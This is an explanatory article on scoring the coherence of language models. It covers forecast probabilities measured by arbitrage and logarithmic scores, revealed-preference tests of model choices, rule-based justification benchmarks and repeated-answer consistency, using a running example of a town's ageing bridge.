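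For the bridge, the bettor sells half a ticket on each event. The bettor collects 0.60 and pays out 0.50 whichever event happens, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10. The nearest coherent answers are 0.5 and 0.5, each 0.1 away from the original answer. For any event and its negation, the arbitrage profit is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities, ignoring sign.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example with three events. They divide a stock's return by its recent standard deviation and call the result $z$. For one stock, a model gave these probabilities:

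| Event | Stated probability | Nearest coherent value | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1 \le z < 0$ | 0.4000 | 0.4111 | Buy one third |
| $0 \le z < 1$ | 0.3833 | 0.3944 | Buy one third |
| $-1 \le z < 1$ | 0.8167 | 0.8056 | Sell one third |

The first two events make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to its probability, 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for a total of 0.2611 and sell a third of a ticket on the whole for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps about 0.0111.

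Readers who don't think in bets can use the second meaning. An arbitrage profit of 0.1 means that at least one answer has to move by ten percentage points before the set obeys the rules of probability, but it doesn't show how many answers have to move. Suppose ten firms compete for one repair contract and a model gives each a 0.2 chance of winning, so the probabilities add up to 2. The arbitrage profit is still 0.1, because lowering every answer to 0.1 repairs the set.

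### A measure that is stricter near 0 and 1

Arbitrage profit is the same for a gap of a given size anywhere on the probability scale, which Paleka and colleagues consider a flaw. They compare a model that gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 with one that gives them 0.89 and 0.01. The probabilities in each pair sum to 0.1 more or less than 1, so both pairs have an arbitrage profit of 0.05. In the second pair, though, the direct answer implies odds on the event of about 8 to 1, while the answer about the negation implies 99 to 1, a difference that would matter to anyone insuring against the negation.

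Their alternative is to let the bettor trade with a logarithmic market maker, a scheme that Robin Hanson proposed for prediction markets. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p'$ receives $\ln p' - \ln p_0$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p') - \ln(1-p_0)$ if it doesn't. Because the price moves as the trader buys, the guaranteed profit normally has a limit even when nobody caps the stakes. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For an event with stated probability $a$ and its negation with stated probability $b$, it is

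$$V(a,b) = -2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right)$$

If the prices for an event and its negation are 0.5 and 0.6, the trader's best move is to change them to about 0.449 and 0.551, which add up to 1. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.106 on the first price and gains 0.117 on the second. If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.096 on the first and loses 0.086 on the second. The profit is about 0.01 either way.

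| Event, negation | Miss from 1 | Arbitrage profit | Logarithmic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.057 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| 0.99, 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.016 |

The two measures can rank the same answers differently. The bridge answers of 0.6 and 0.6 are the worst in the table by arbitrage profit, but 0.89 and 0.01 are worse by the logarithmic measure. The measures also have different units, so their values should never be averaged together.

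Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the logarithmic measure reaches 0.01, which is roughly its value for answers of 0.5 and 0.6. They allow some tolerance because a forecaster that gives a candidate 48 percent on one run and 50 percent on the next is still useful. They also offer a statistical version of the test, based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and counts how often each event occurs. This version flags only contradictions too large to be explained by that forecaster's sampling error. Answers of 0.5 and 0.59 just pass.

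With the logarithmic measure, a model that answers 1 to both an event and its negation gets an infinite score, whereas the arbitrage profit for the same pair is 0.5. One such pair makes the average infinite, so an evaluator who uses the logarithmic measure has to move answers of 0 and 1 slightly towards 0.5 first, and should report by how much.

### Small checks and whole sets

Paleka and colleagues apply their measure to groups of two to four questions, with each group built around one rule. The table shows six of their ten checks. The last column gives how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, failed each check on questions that resolve by 2028, when it reasoned before answering.

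| Check | Rule | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 49% |
| Consequence, where A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 7% |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 23% |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 58% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 66% |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 35% |

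Consequence and And are inequalities, which leave room for error, and that probably explains part of their low failure rates.

For the conditional check, the bettor needs a bet that is called off if its condition isn't met. A bet that a bridge closure will last more than a year, for example, is called off if the bridge stays open. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 that the bridge closes, 0.6 that it stays closed for more than a year if it closes, and 0.2 that it closes and stays closed for more than a year. The last probability should be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The bettor can guarantee a profit of about 0.013, so the model fails the check.

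Small checks are easy to interpret because each failure shows which rule was broken. They can also miss contradictions that only appear in a larger set of answers. Suppose a town has three bridges, and the model gives each bridge a 0.5 probability of closing and each pair a probability of 0 of both closing. Each pair passes the And check. But if no two bridges can close together, the three individual probabilities can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5. The linear program, run on all six answers at once, finds an arbitrage profit of about 0.083.

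Checking full coherence can take a lot of computation. Ten yes-or-no events with no known relations between them allow 1,024 cases, and thirty allow more than a billion. Dragonevskiy points out that the check is NP-complete in general, so no known method stays fast as the number of events grows. Evaluators can instead check small groups of events, whose score never exceeds the score of the full set, or choose events that share a few underlying cases.

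### Writing questions whose relations are certain

Everything so far assumes that the evaluator knows how the events relate. With questions about the real world, an incorrect negation can make a coherent model look incoherent. For example, "Will the bridge close before 2036?" and "Will the bridge be open in 2036?" are not opposites, because a bridge can close and reopen.

Paleka and colleagues automated the writing, starting from single questions of three kinds: 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, 1,000 that a model derived from news articles, and others that GPT-4o wrote from scratch on topics such as space or the economy. Each question has a title, detailed conditions for answering yes, and a date. GPT-4o screened the questions for clear conditions and for titles that matched the details.

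GPT-4o then combined the questions into groups. Random combinations produce questions that nobody would ask, such as what SpaceX will be worth if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows by 40 percent. So a model rated up to 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated for each check. In a further step, a model rejected groups that did not fit their rule, for example because the second question was not the negation of the first. The forecaster under test saw each remaining question separately.

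The instructions for the 2028 set gave 1 October 2024 as the date of writing so that the questions would not already have answers. One question is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3 percent a year for three years running, and another is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The pipeline used 900 such questions to build 300 groups for each of the ten checks.

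A language model wrote the negations and another call to a language model approved them, so some of the recorded failures must come from faulty questions. An evaluator using this method should read a sample of the failed groups by hand before attributing the failures to the forecaster.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar avoided the problem by building events out of numbers. They drew 50 trading days from late 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. The edges −1, 0 and 1 divide the scaled return $z$ into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise. Excluding the impossible event and the certain one, these ranges form 14 events, such as "a small fall or a large rise". The relations between these events hold by construction, and the linear program is tiny because there are only four cases.

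Andrews and Sarkar gave the models sixty past returns without the company's name and asked each of the 14 questions in a separate session, with answers to four decimal places. They collected 365,100 answers across all 15 models and the further experiments.

GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest mean arbitrage profit, 0.0021, or about a fifth of a cent per dollar staked. Its profit reached at least a tenth of a cent on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least one cent on six. Rounding to four decimals could account for no more than 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had a mean of 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. Its answers were not much more coherent than those of a model that answered 0.5 to all 14 questions, which would score 0.25. That model's probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 2, and at least one of them would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.25 to bring the total down to 1.

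GPT-OSS-120B, from August 2025, beat newer models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026. Andrews and Sarkar had chosen it for closer study because it looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data, so its lead is less surprising. Still, 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed in arbitrage profit by more than sampling error would explain, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score.

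Contradictions grow when questions link several outcomes. On each of the 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar showed GPT-OSS-120B both stocks and asked about each separately. They then added 16 joint questions, such as whether stock A would rise a little while stock B fell a lot. The joint questions raised the mean arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the original score.

Part of this is automatic, since adding events can never lower the score. Comparing sets of equal size separates that effect from the effect of logical relations between the questions. Every set had four questions about one stock and four joint questions. In a "linked" set, the four joint questions covered every way in which stock A could land in one particular range, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, the joint questions belonged to different ranges, so this constraint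 did not apply. Linked sets scored 0.00097 higher for two stocks, and a similar comparison across two days gave a difference of 0.0021, so the extra logical relation matters even when the number of questions stays the same.

For a single trading day, the mean arbitrage profit was 0.0080 at two years ahead and 0.0070 at five, compared with 0.0077 for the ten-year forecasts. All three are more than three times the next-day figure, but they hardly vary with how far ahead the date is. The higher profits may therefore be due to the longer instructions, which asked the model to assume that the company would still be listed on a stock market, rather than to the remoteness of the date.

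Contradictions seem to be much larger on questions about politics, business and similar subjects than on stock returns, where consistency is easier because every session starts from the same sixty numbers. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with news searches on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each one: its negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must come true, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The mean squared error on negations was 0.047, so the probabilities of an event and its negation typically added up to about 0.22 above or below 1. For the sets of alternatives, the total was typically off by about 0.47.

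*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports more favorable results. It tested models on prediction markets, found that most of them handled mutually exclusive and nested outcomes correctly, and describes this ability as largely mature. A model can handle such structures correctly and still contradict itself when related questions are asked in different sessions, so the disagreement may be due to how the questions are asked.

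### The way of asking changes the score

Andrews and Sarkar tested this directly with GPT-OSS-120B. When they put all 14 questions into one prompt, in random order, the incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event together with its complement also reduced incoherence, but pairing more loosely related events made the answers less coherent than asking one question at a time.

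When a model rates two statements in the same prompt, it can compare them and apply the rule that connects them. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) makes this point about a test in which a model rates the chance that a keen hiker drives a truck for a living, and the chance that he drives a truck and also belongs to a birdwatching club. The second can't be more likely than the first. Separate prompts don't allow this comparison, and their answers also include any random variation between calls.

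Asking related questions together does not always make a system's answers more coherent. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. Jev answered ten linked questions about each of 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. The probabilities it gave to an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, whether Jev answered the questions separately or received all ten in a single request.

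The choice between separate sessions and a joint prompt depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Separate sessions show what users get, because different people ask related questions on different days and compare the answers later. A joint prompt shows whether the model can give coherent probabilities when the related questions appear together. For a town that will consult the model one question at a time, the separate-session score is the relevant one, and a good joint-prompt score would be falsely reassuring.

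Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much of its incoherence is random. Averaging the answers barely reduced it for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers rarely changed. For the forecaster in Yuan and colleagues' test, averaging ten runs per question cut violations on negations and sets of alternatives by 42 percent and those on chains of events by 53 percent. This forecaster searches the news and probably finds different articles each time, which would make its answers vary more.

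Li and colleagues sent every question to Jev twice and calculated how incoherent its answers would look if the variation between the two runs were the only cause. The result was 0.013, about a fifth of the 0.064 they had measured, so most of Jev's incoherence is systematic. Jev tends to overestimate the probability of any single label, so its probabilities for the three labels add up to 1.14 on average. Any evaluation that uses separate sessions should include a repeat run, which costs little.

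Irrelevant remarks can increase incoherence more than randomness does. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking the question, and the worst notes made incoherence roughly ten times as large. The two most harmful were an admission of ignorance that included a number ("my gut says the probability is around 70%") and an expression of optimism ("I'm feeling really optimistic about this"). Mentioning a phone battery at 70 percent or a cup of coffee also increased incoherence. Optimism might conceivably count as evidence about a stock, but even then it should shift all the related probabilities together and leave them coherent.

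Telling the model how many of the sixty returns fell in each range made its answers more coherent. Telling it to count the returns itself and start from the proportions made its answers much less coherent, perhaps because it counted differently in different sessions. Adding a news headline about the company also reduced coherence.

Scores also depend on how the evaluator obtains the probability. An evaluator can ask the model to state a number or, with an open-weight model, compute the probability that its next word is "yes". Li and colleagues did both with Qwen3.8-27B. The average miss on negations was 0.122 for stated numbers and 0.293 for next-word probabilities. Judged by its next-word probabilities, the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, whereas judged by its stated numbers, it leaned towards accepting both. Dragonevskiy found something similar in small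 open models. Their answers were nearly coherent within one question format, but a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 from bets across formats or on negations.

An arbitrage profit therefore depends on both the model and how the questions are asked, so two models are comparable only if the evaluator asked both in the same way. Andrews adds that all the questions in a set should assign the model the same role, since it isn't clear that a "cautious engineer" and a "stock trader" ought to agree. Contradictions between different wordings of a question within one role still count.

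### Which events, and how sure

A score also depends on which events the evaluator chooses. Any single probability between 0 and 1 is coherent, so a model that answers only one question has an arbitrage profit of zero. Paleka and colleagues note that a model that answers 0.5 to everything passes every negation check. It would fail the stock test, though, because its probabilities for the four ranges would sum to 2.

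The choice of check matters because a model can pass one and often fail another. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested in English whether models gave two things together a probability no higher than that of either one alone, and whether their probabilities moved steadily in one direction as a "dose" increased. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never failed the first check, but failed the second in 33 and 29 percent of cases. Improvement on one check also doesn't guarantee improvement on the others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied Paleka and colleagues' checks to a small model before and after further training on forecasting. Violations of the And rule fell by 75 percent, but results on the negation check got worse.

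It helps to fix the list of events before seeing any answers and to publish it with the score. The list should include sets of three or more alternatives, because a model can do well on negations and still fail on these larger sets, as Jev did. Its probabilities should have summed to 1, but they missed by 0.064 on negations and by 0.141 across three labels.

A coherence score cannot detect that a coherent forecaster is wrong, whichever events the evaluator chooses. The forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by 150 percent gets a perfect zero, and so does one that assigns each of the four ranges a probability of 0.25 every day without looking at the returns. An evaluator can catch both by comparing their answers with the evidence. Repairing incoherent probabilities, as some have proposed, may likewise bring them no closer to the truth.

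Extreme confidence can also give a real model a misleadingly good coherence score. If a model puts a statement near 0 or 1 and its negation near the opposite extreme, the two probabilities will sum to nearly 1. Dragonevskiy found that a model with seven billion parameters had almost no measurable incoherence after training against Dutch books, but it was also almost completely certain about most items. To control for this, Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B only on pairs where the two gave similar probabilities to the statement itself. Jev's average miss fell to 0.028 and Qwen's next-word figure to 0.257, so confidence did not explain the difference. Where such matching is impractical, a plot of the stated probabilities beside the score will show whether a model was coherent on hard questions or just certain about everything.

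## Scoring choices and rule-bound decisions against formal rules

The town with the ageing bridge may ask the model to divide a repair budget. A budget is neither true nor false, and the rules of probability don't apply to it, but choices can still be inconsistent with one another. Economists have a test for this that works on any finite list of purchases.

### Two shopping baskets

Suppose a model spends an income of 10 on two goods. When the first good costs 2 and the second costs 1, it buys 4 units of the first and 2 of the second. When the prices swap, it buys 2 units of the first and 4 of the second.

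| Prices | Basket bought | Its cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (4, 2) | 10 | 8 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 10 | 8 |

On the first occasion, the model bought (4, 2) when it could have bought (2, 4) and had 2 left over, so it revealed a preference for (4, 2). On the second, it bought (2, 4) when (4, 2) would have left 2 over, so it revealed the opposite preference. If the model prefers more to less, no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases.

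The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) extends this reasoning to longer lists. Buying a basket reveals that the buyer likes it at least as much as anything else the same money would have bought. These comparisons form chains, so a buyer who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C also reveals one for A over C. If a chain leads from A to B, the buyer violates the axiom by buying B when A costs strictly less.

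The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases passes this test if and only if some utility function explains it. A utility function gives every basket a score, with higher scores for more goods, and it explains the purchases if no affordable basket ever scored higher than the one the buyer chose. To check for such a function, look for two numbers per purchase, a utility $u_t$ and a positive value of extra money $\lambda_t$, that satisfy

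$$u_s-u_t\le\lambda_t\,p_t\cdot(x_s-x_t)\quad\text{for all } s,t$$

where $x_t$ is the basket bought at prices $p_t$. In the example this requires $u_2-u_1\le-2\lambda_1$ and $u_1-u_2\le-2\lambda_2$. Adding the two gives $0\le-2(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)$, which is impossible.

### The efficiency index

Detailed records of one person's choices almost always contain some violation, as *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes, so researchers usually report a graded score. For the Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI), a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that cost at most a share $e$ of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest $e$ at which no contradiction remains. In the example, each rejected basket cost 8 out of 10, so the contradiction survives for any $e$ above 0.8 and the index is 0.8. On each occasion, the model paid 10 when 8 would have bought a basket that it ranked higher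 in its other purchase.

The index can equal 1 even when purchases violate the axiom. Suppose the model buys (4, 2) as before, and later, with an income of 11 and prices of (1, 2), buys (3, 4). On the first occasion (3, 4) would have cost exactly 10, the same as (4, 2), and on the second (4, 2) would have cost only 8, so the purchases break the axiom. But any $e$ below 1 removes the exact tie, so the index is still 1. Andrews shows that drawing prices at random from a continuous range avoids this problem, because exact ties then have probability zero.

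He also discusses money pump indices, which measure how much a trader could extract from the inconsistent buyer. In the first example, a trader could buy each basket where it costs 8 and sell it where the model pays 10, making a profit of 4 on sales of 20. These indices are positive whenever the axiom fails, but they can jump when the choices change slightly.

### Beliefs and preferences together

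A model can have coherent probabilities and consistent preferences, yet make choices that don't fit both. In 2015 the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published a test that checks beliefs and preferences together. Suppose a model buys tickets that each pay $1 if it rains tomorrow, or $1 if it stays dry. With a budget of $4 and every ticket priced at $1, it buys one rain ticket and three dry ones. With a budget of $10 and rain tickets at $2, it buys four rain tickets and two dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost $6 at the first prices, more than the $4 budget. But a cautious buyer would hold more dry tickets at equal prices only if dry weather is at least as likely as rain, and would hold more rain tickets at double the price only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. No single belief fits both purchases. The general test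 multiplies price ratios over sets of comparisons like these, chosen so that the unknown beliefs cancel out. If any product is above 1, the purchases fail. They pass if and only if one set of beliefs and one utility function for money, with no taste for risk, explain them all. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no study that ran this test on language models.

### What a pass rules out

Most consistency checks look for a particular mistake, so a model can pass ten of them and fail the eleventh. Andrews argues that tests built on these theorems, and on de Finetti's theorem for probabilities, are complete. If a list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function explains it. Any further test that faulted the model on the same purchases would therefore also fault a perfect utility maximiser who had bought the same things. (The model need not have a utility function in any deeper sense.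 *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) makes the same point about human shoppers, who don't consciously maximise anything.)

This argument covers only the purchases already collected, and further purchases may reveal a contradiction. It also doesn't show that the model's beliefs and aims are good, since a model that spent a family's whole food budget on sugar at every set of prices would score a perfect 1.

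A pass also means little when almost any choices would pass. In the first example, a shopper who split the income at random on each occasion would satisfy GARP eight times out of nine. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) proves that with a fixed number of budgets, the proportion of possible choices that satisfy the axiom approaches 1 as the number of goods grows. Andrews would like richer tests than the two-good ones common so far, but these will need many more budgets as well as more goods. An evaluator can check whether a test is demanding enough by scoring random choices on the same budgets.

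### How consistently recent models choose

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that results of this kind depend on the prompt, the model version and the domain. The measurements vary widely, and much of the variation seems to come from how researchers posed the questions.

Models do best when they divide money between two options. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models divide 100 points between two accounts, one of which, chosen at random, would pay out. They repeated this under 25 different exchange rates. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had an average efficiency index of 1.000, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.980 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.953. Human averages in comparable experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980, and all four models scored significantly higher than random choices. However, the models could see their earlier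 answers, which presumably makes consistency easier. When all 25 questions came in a single prompt, GPT-4o still scored 0.999 but Qwen fell to 0.739.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investment portfolios. Every model always preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. Transitivity scores (a model that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C) ranged from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.000 for four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models did much worse when the presentation changed. Most models strongly favoured one label when offered the same portfolio twice, under the labels A and B. This bias is harmless when the options are identical, but it can decide a close choice. Adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse than one of the original two also shifted the odds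 between those two, most of all for Gemma 4.

Consistency looks weaker when the options are events in the world. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared each version with 30 unrelated statements. A model should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the model's rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the versions became more desirable.

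| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The standard is strict because each rate comes from 20 trials, so a single changed answer can produce a fall. Such noise can't easily explain the gap between the two columns. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models follow the axioms of expected utility more closely when they reason before answering.

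It is less clear that bigger models choose more consistently. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model did best. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then start on the task they chose. They found that generally more capable models produced fewer cycles (choosing A over B, B over C and C over A). But several of the models strongly favoured one position on the page. Because the order was random, a model that always chose the first task would produce cycles in about a quarter of triples. Some of the improvement may therefore come from weaker position bias rather than more settled preferences.

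The order of the options can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If the questions always list the options in the same order, a model that always picks the first one appears to have a perfect ranking, which reverses when the order does. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two wrongs was worse. Each set of questions covered all 21 pairs of seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, and they asked every pair in both orders. A single ranking fitted the model's leanings in 36 of 60 sets, whereas random answers would do so in about one set in 400. The model favoured the higher-ranked wrong with a probability of at least 0.9 every time in only 8 sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

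Averaging hid most of this inconsistency. After Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's twelve sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. For three of the four models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues call the result an artifact. Buchanan and Foster combine the two orders before scoring transitivity in order to remove position bias, and this may be one reason their scores are so high. Combining orders is reasonable for finding out what the model would prefer without the bias. But a user who asks once, in one order, gets the biased answer, so an evaluator should report the uncombined score too.

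Contradictory choices need not be random. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B would rather sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive than an old woman, but also the old woman than the athlete. Across seven open-weight models, the inconsistencies were too large to be independent noise around one ranking, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. Chawla and colleagues suggest that the models reflect plural preferences. But explaining some models' answers about which of two cities has more people also took several rankings, even though only one ranking of cities by population is correct. At least some of the extra rankings must therefore come from something other than values.

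### Rules that somebody wrote down

Most of the rules that matter to a town, an insurer or a hospital are regulations or policies rather than axioms. Suppose a town's code requires it to post a weight limit on a bridge if an engineer recommends one or if more than a quarter of the main beams are rusty, unless the bridge is already closed. The model answers, "Post a limit, because more than a quarter of the beams are rusty." The decision is right because the file contains an engineer's letter recommending a limit, but the stated reason is wrong because two of the eight beams are rusty, which is exactly a quarter and not more. The answer also omits the exception, although the 2024 traffic count of 5,200 vehicles a day shows that it doesn't apply.

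To score such answers, the evaluator writes out in advance what a full justification must contain: each condition in the rule, the evidence that settles it, and how the conditions combine. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RGDT-Bench*, did this for four kinds of case, which involve policies, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions. Each case gives the model a question, some facts and the rules. In some versions they added misleadingly similar passages, or left the relevant ones inside a longer document. A language model then extracts the claims from the answer's reasoning without seeing the reference justification, and a fixed program runs five checks:

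- **Rule use:** each judgment rests on the rule that governs it.
- **Condition:** the answer states every required judgment, and each one agrees with the reference.
- **Evidence:** the supplied material supports those judgments.
- **Aggregation:** the answer combines the conditions as the rule prescribes, and its reasoning leads to the decision it gives.
- **Outcome:** the decision itself is correct.

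A justification counts as complete only if it passes all five. Six open-weight models gave 16 answers to each of 904 prompts. These are the results for the larger model in each family:

| Model | Correct decision | Complete justification | Correct decisions with an incomplete justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
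| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |
| Average of all six models | 69.4% | 45.2% | 40.2% |

Someone who checked only the decisions would have accepted many answers with incomplete or mistaken grounds. Failures to use the rules correctly contributed most to these flaws. Explicitly telling the models to cover every condition, rule and piece of evidence reduced the average gap by only one or two percentage points.

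The 40 percent figure counts omissions as well as errors. If a claimant must meet three conditions and clearly fails one, "refused, because the claim came too late" is a sound argument for refusal, but it fails the benchmark if it skips the other two conditions. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard is stricter than a sufficient proof. The standard suits a refusal letter, since a claimant who learns of only one defect may fix it and then be refused again. It is too strict for a quick internal decision, where an evaluator could instead accept any set of grounds that settles the case.

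General-purpose LLM judges are poor at spotting these gaps. Zhao and colleagues gave 18 existing evaluators the case and the answer, but not the reference justification. The LLM judges among them also got a detailed rubric. Among answers with correct decisions, the best evaluator ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 56 percent. The program that used the reference justification agreed with expert reviewers on 87 percent of answers. Using an LLM judge therefore doesn't remove the need to write out the conditions, which is slow but for a fixed statute has to be done only once per type of case.

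### Which rules bind

An evaluator who marks a model down for breaking an axiom of rational choice needs a reason, because nobody enacted these axioms as a town enacts its code. The usual reason for requiring transitivity is the money pump. A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money. That is a good reason to require transitivity of a model that trades or advises people who trade.

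Other axioms are more open to dispute. When people can bet on drawing a red ball from either an urn that is half red and half black or one with an unknown mix, many choose the known urn, and they choose it again when the bet is on black. No single probability for the unknown urn explains both choices, since red and black would each need a chance below one half. Tak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, also strongly preferred known odds. Standard expected utility theory treats this pattern as irrational, but some theorists consider it sensible caution. The theory also assumes that money is equally useful whatever happens, which is doubtful because a town may need money more after its bridge closes.

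Andrews notes that weaker sets of axioms allow for both, and that finite tests exist for several of them. The evaluator should name the set before seeing any answers. Where experts disagree about an axiom, *Ever since Ellsberg* offers a practical solution, a series of efficiency scores for nested standards from GARP alone to full expected utility. If a model scores 0.98 on the weaker standard and 0.80 on the stricter one, a reader who rejects the disputed axiom can ignore the difference.

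The right rule may also depend on who uses the model. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a system serving many people might reasonably draw on several moral rankings, while one that applies a protocol in a high-stakes setting should stick to one.

Research on heuristics raises a deeper objection, that breaking a formal norm can make judgments more accurate. Polonioli recounts findings by Gerd Gigerenzer and others that simple rules of thumb that violate transitivity can outperform methods that satisfy it. For example, a rule for finding the riskier of two bridges might pick the older one, unless their ages differ by less than ten years, and then pick the rustier one. For bridges aged 60, 52 and 44 with one, two and three rusty beams, the rule is intransitive. It rates the second riskier than the first, the third riskier than the second, and the first riskier than the third. It could still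 be more accurate than a complex formula fitted to a few past closures.

The findings are disputed, but even if they hold, at least one of the three verdicts in the cycle is false, because the bridges have some true order of risk. The research shows that a method with some contradictions can make fewer mistakes overall than a method with none. A violation is therefore good evidence of an error somewhere, but weak evidence about which of two models is more accurate. Researchers also established that these heuristics succeed by testing them on questions with known answers. When the truth is unknown, nobody can assume that a model's contradictions come with greater accuracy.

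The objection does not apply when the rule itself defines the right answer. If the law grants a benefit to people over 65, no shortcut can judge eligibility more accurately than the rule does. A medical protocol is different because it exists to make patients better, so a doctor who departs from it may be right. For such protocols, the evaluator should let the model depart from the rule if it states that it is doing so and explains why, and should count these cases separately from those where the model misapplied the rule.

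## Scoring whether a model's answers and reasons agree

If a model tells a town on Monday that its bridge needs a weight limit and on Tuesday, given the same file, that it doesn't, we can tell that one answer is wrong without checking the town code. The easiest way to find such contradictions is to ask the same question again. The other tests take more work because someone has to reword the question, alter a detail, have the model judge the same material in two ways, or check its reasons against its verdict.

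### Asking the same question again

For a yes-or-no question, the score is the share of answer pairs that match. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed it for LLM judges by collecting each verdict five times, which gives ten pairs. If four of the five verdicts are yes, six of the ten pairs match and the score is 0.6. For probabilities, an evaluator can report the gap between the highest and lowest answers.

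A low consistency score means that a user who asks once gets an answer that depends partly on luck. A high score is harder to interpret because it depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* put 296 questions to a small forecasting model ten times at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66 to 30 percent. Accuracy stayed near 37 percent throughout, and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50 percent. Lowering the temperature could therefore have doubled this model's consistency score without making it more accurate. Models should be compared at the temperature their users will get, since a perfect score at temperature zero provides very little information.

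### Ten answers in free text

Counting matches is easy when the answers are yes or no. Suppose the town instead asks the model ten times what is most likely to close its bridge, and gets ten differently worded sentences. "Scour at one of the piers" and "the river washing soil away from under a pier" are the same answer, so the evaluator has to group the sentences by meaning before counting matches.

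The usual method puts two answers in one group if each follows from the other. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tests this with a small language model trained to recognise when one text follows from another, and requires a probability above 0.5 in both directions. For example, "a pier will fail" follows from "a pier will fail and the beams will rust through", but the longer answer doesn't follow from the shorter one, so they belong in different groups. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) instead groups answers by a numerical measure of similarity. This is convenient across languages but riskier, because "the bridge will close" and "the bridge won't close" are similar sentences with opposite meanings.

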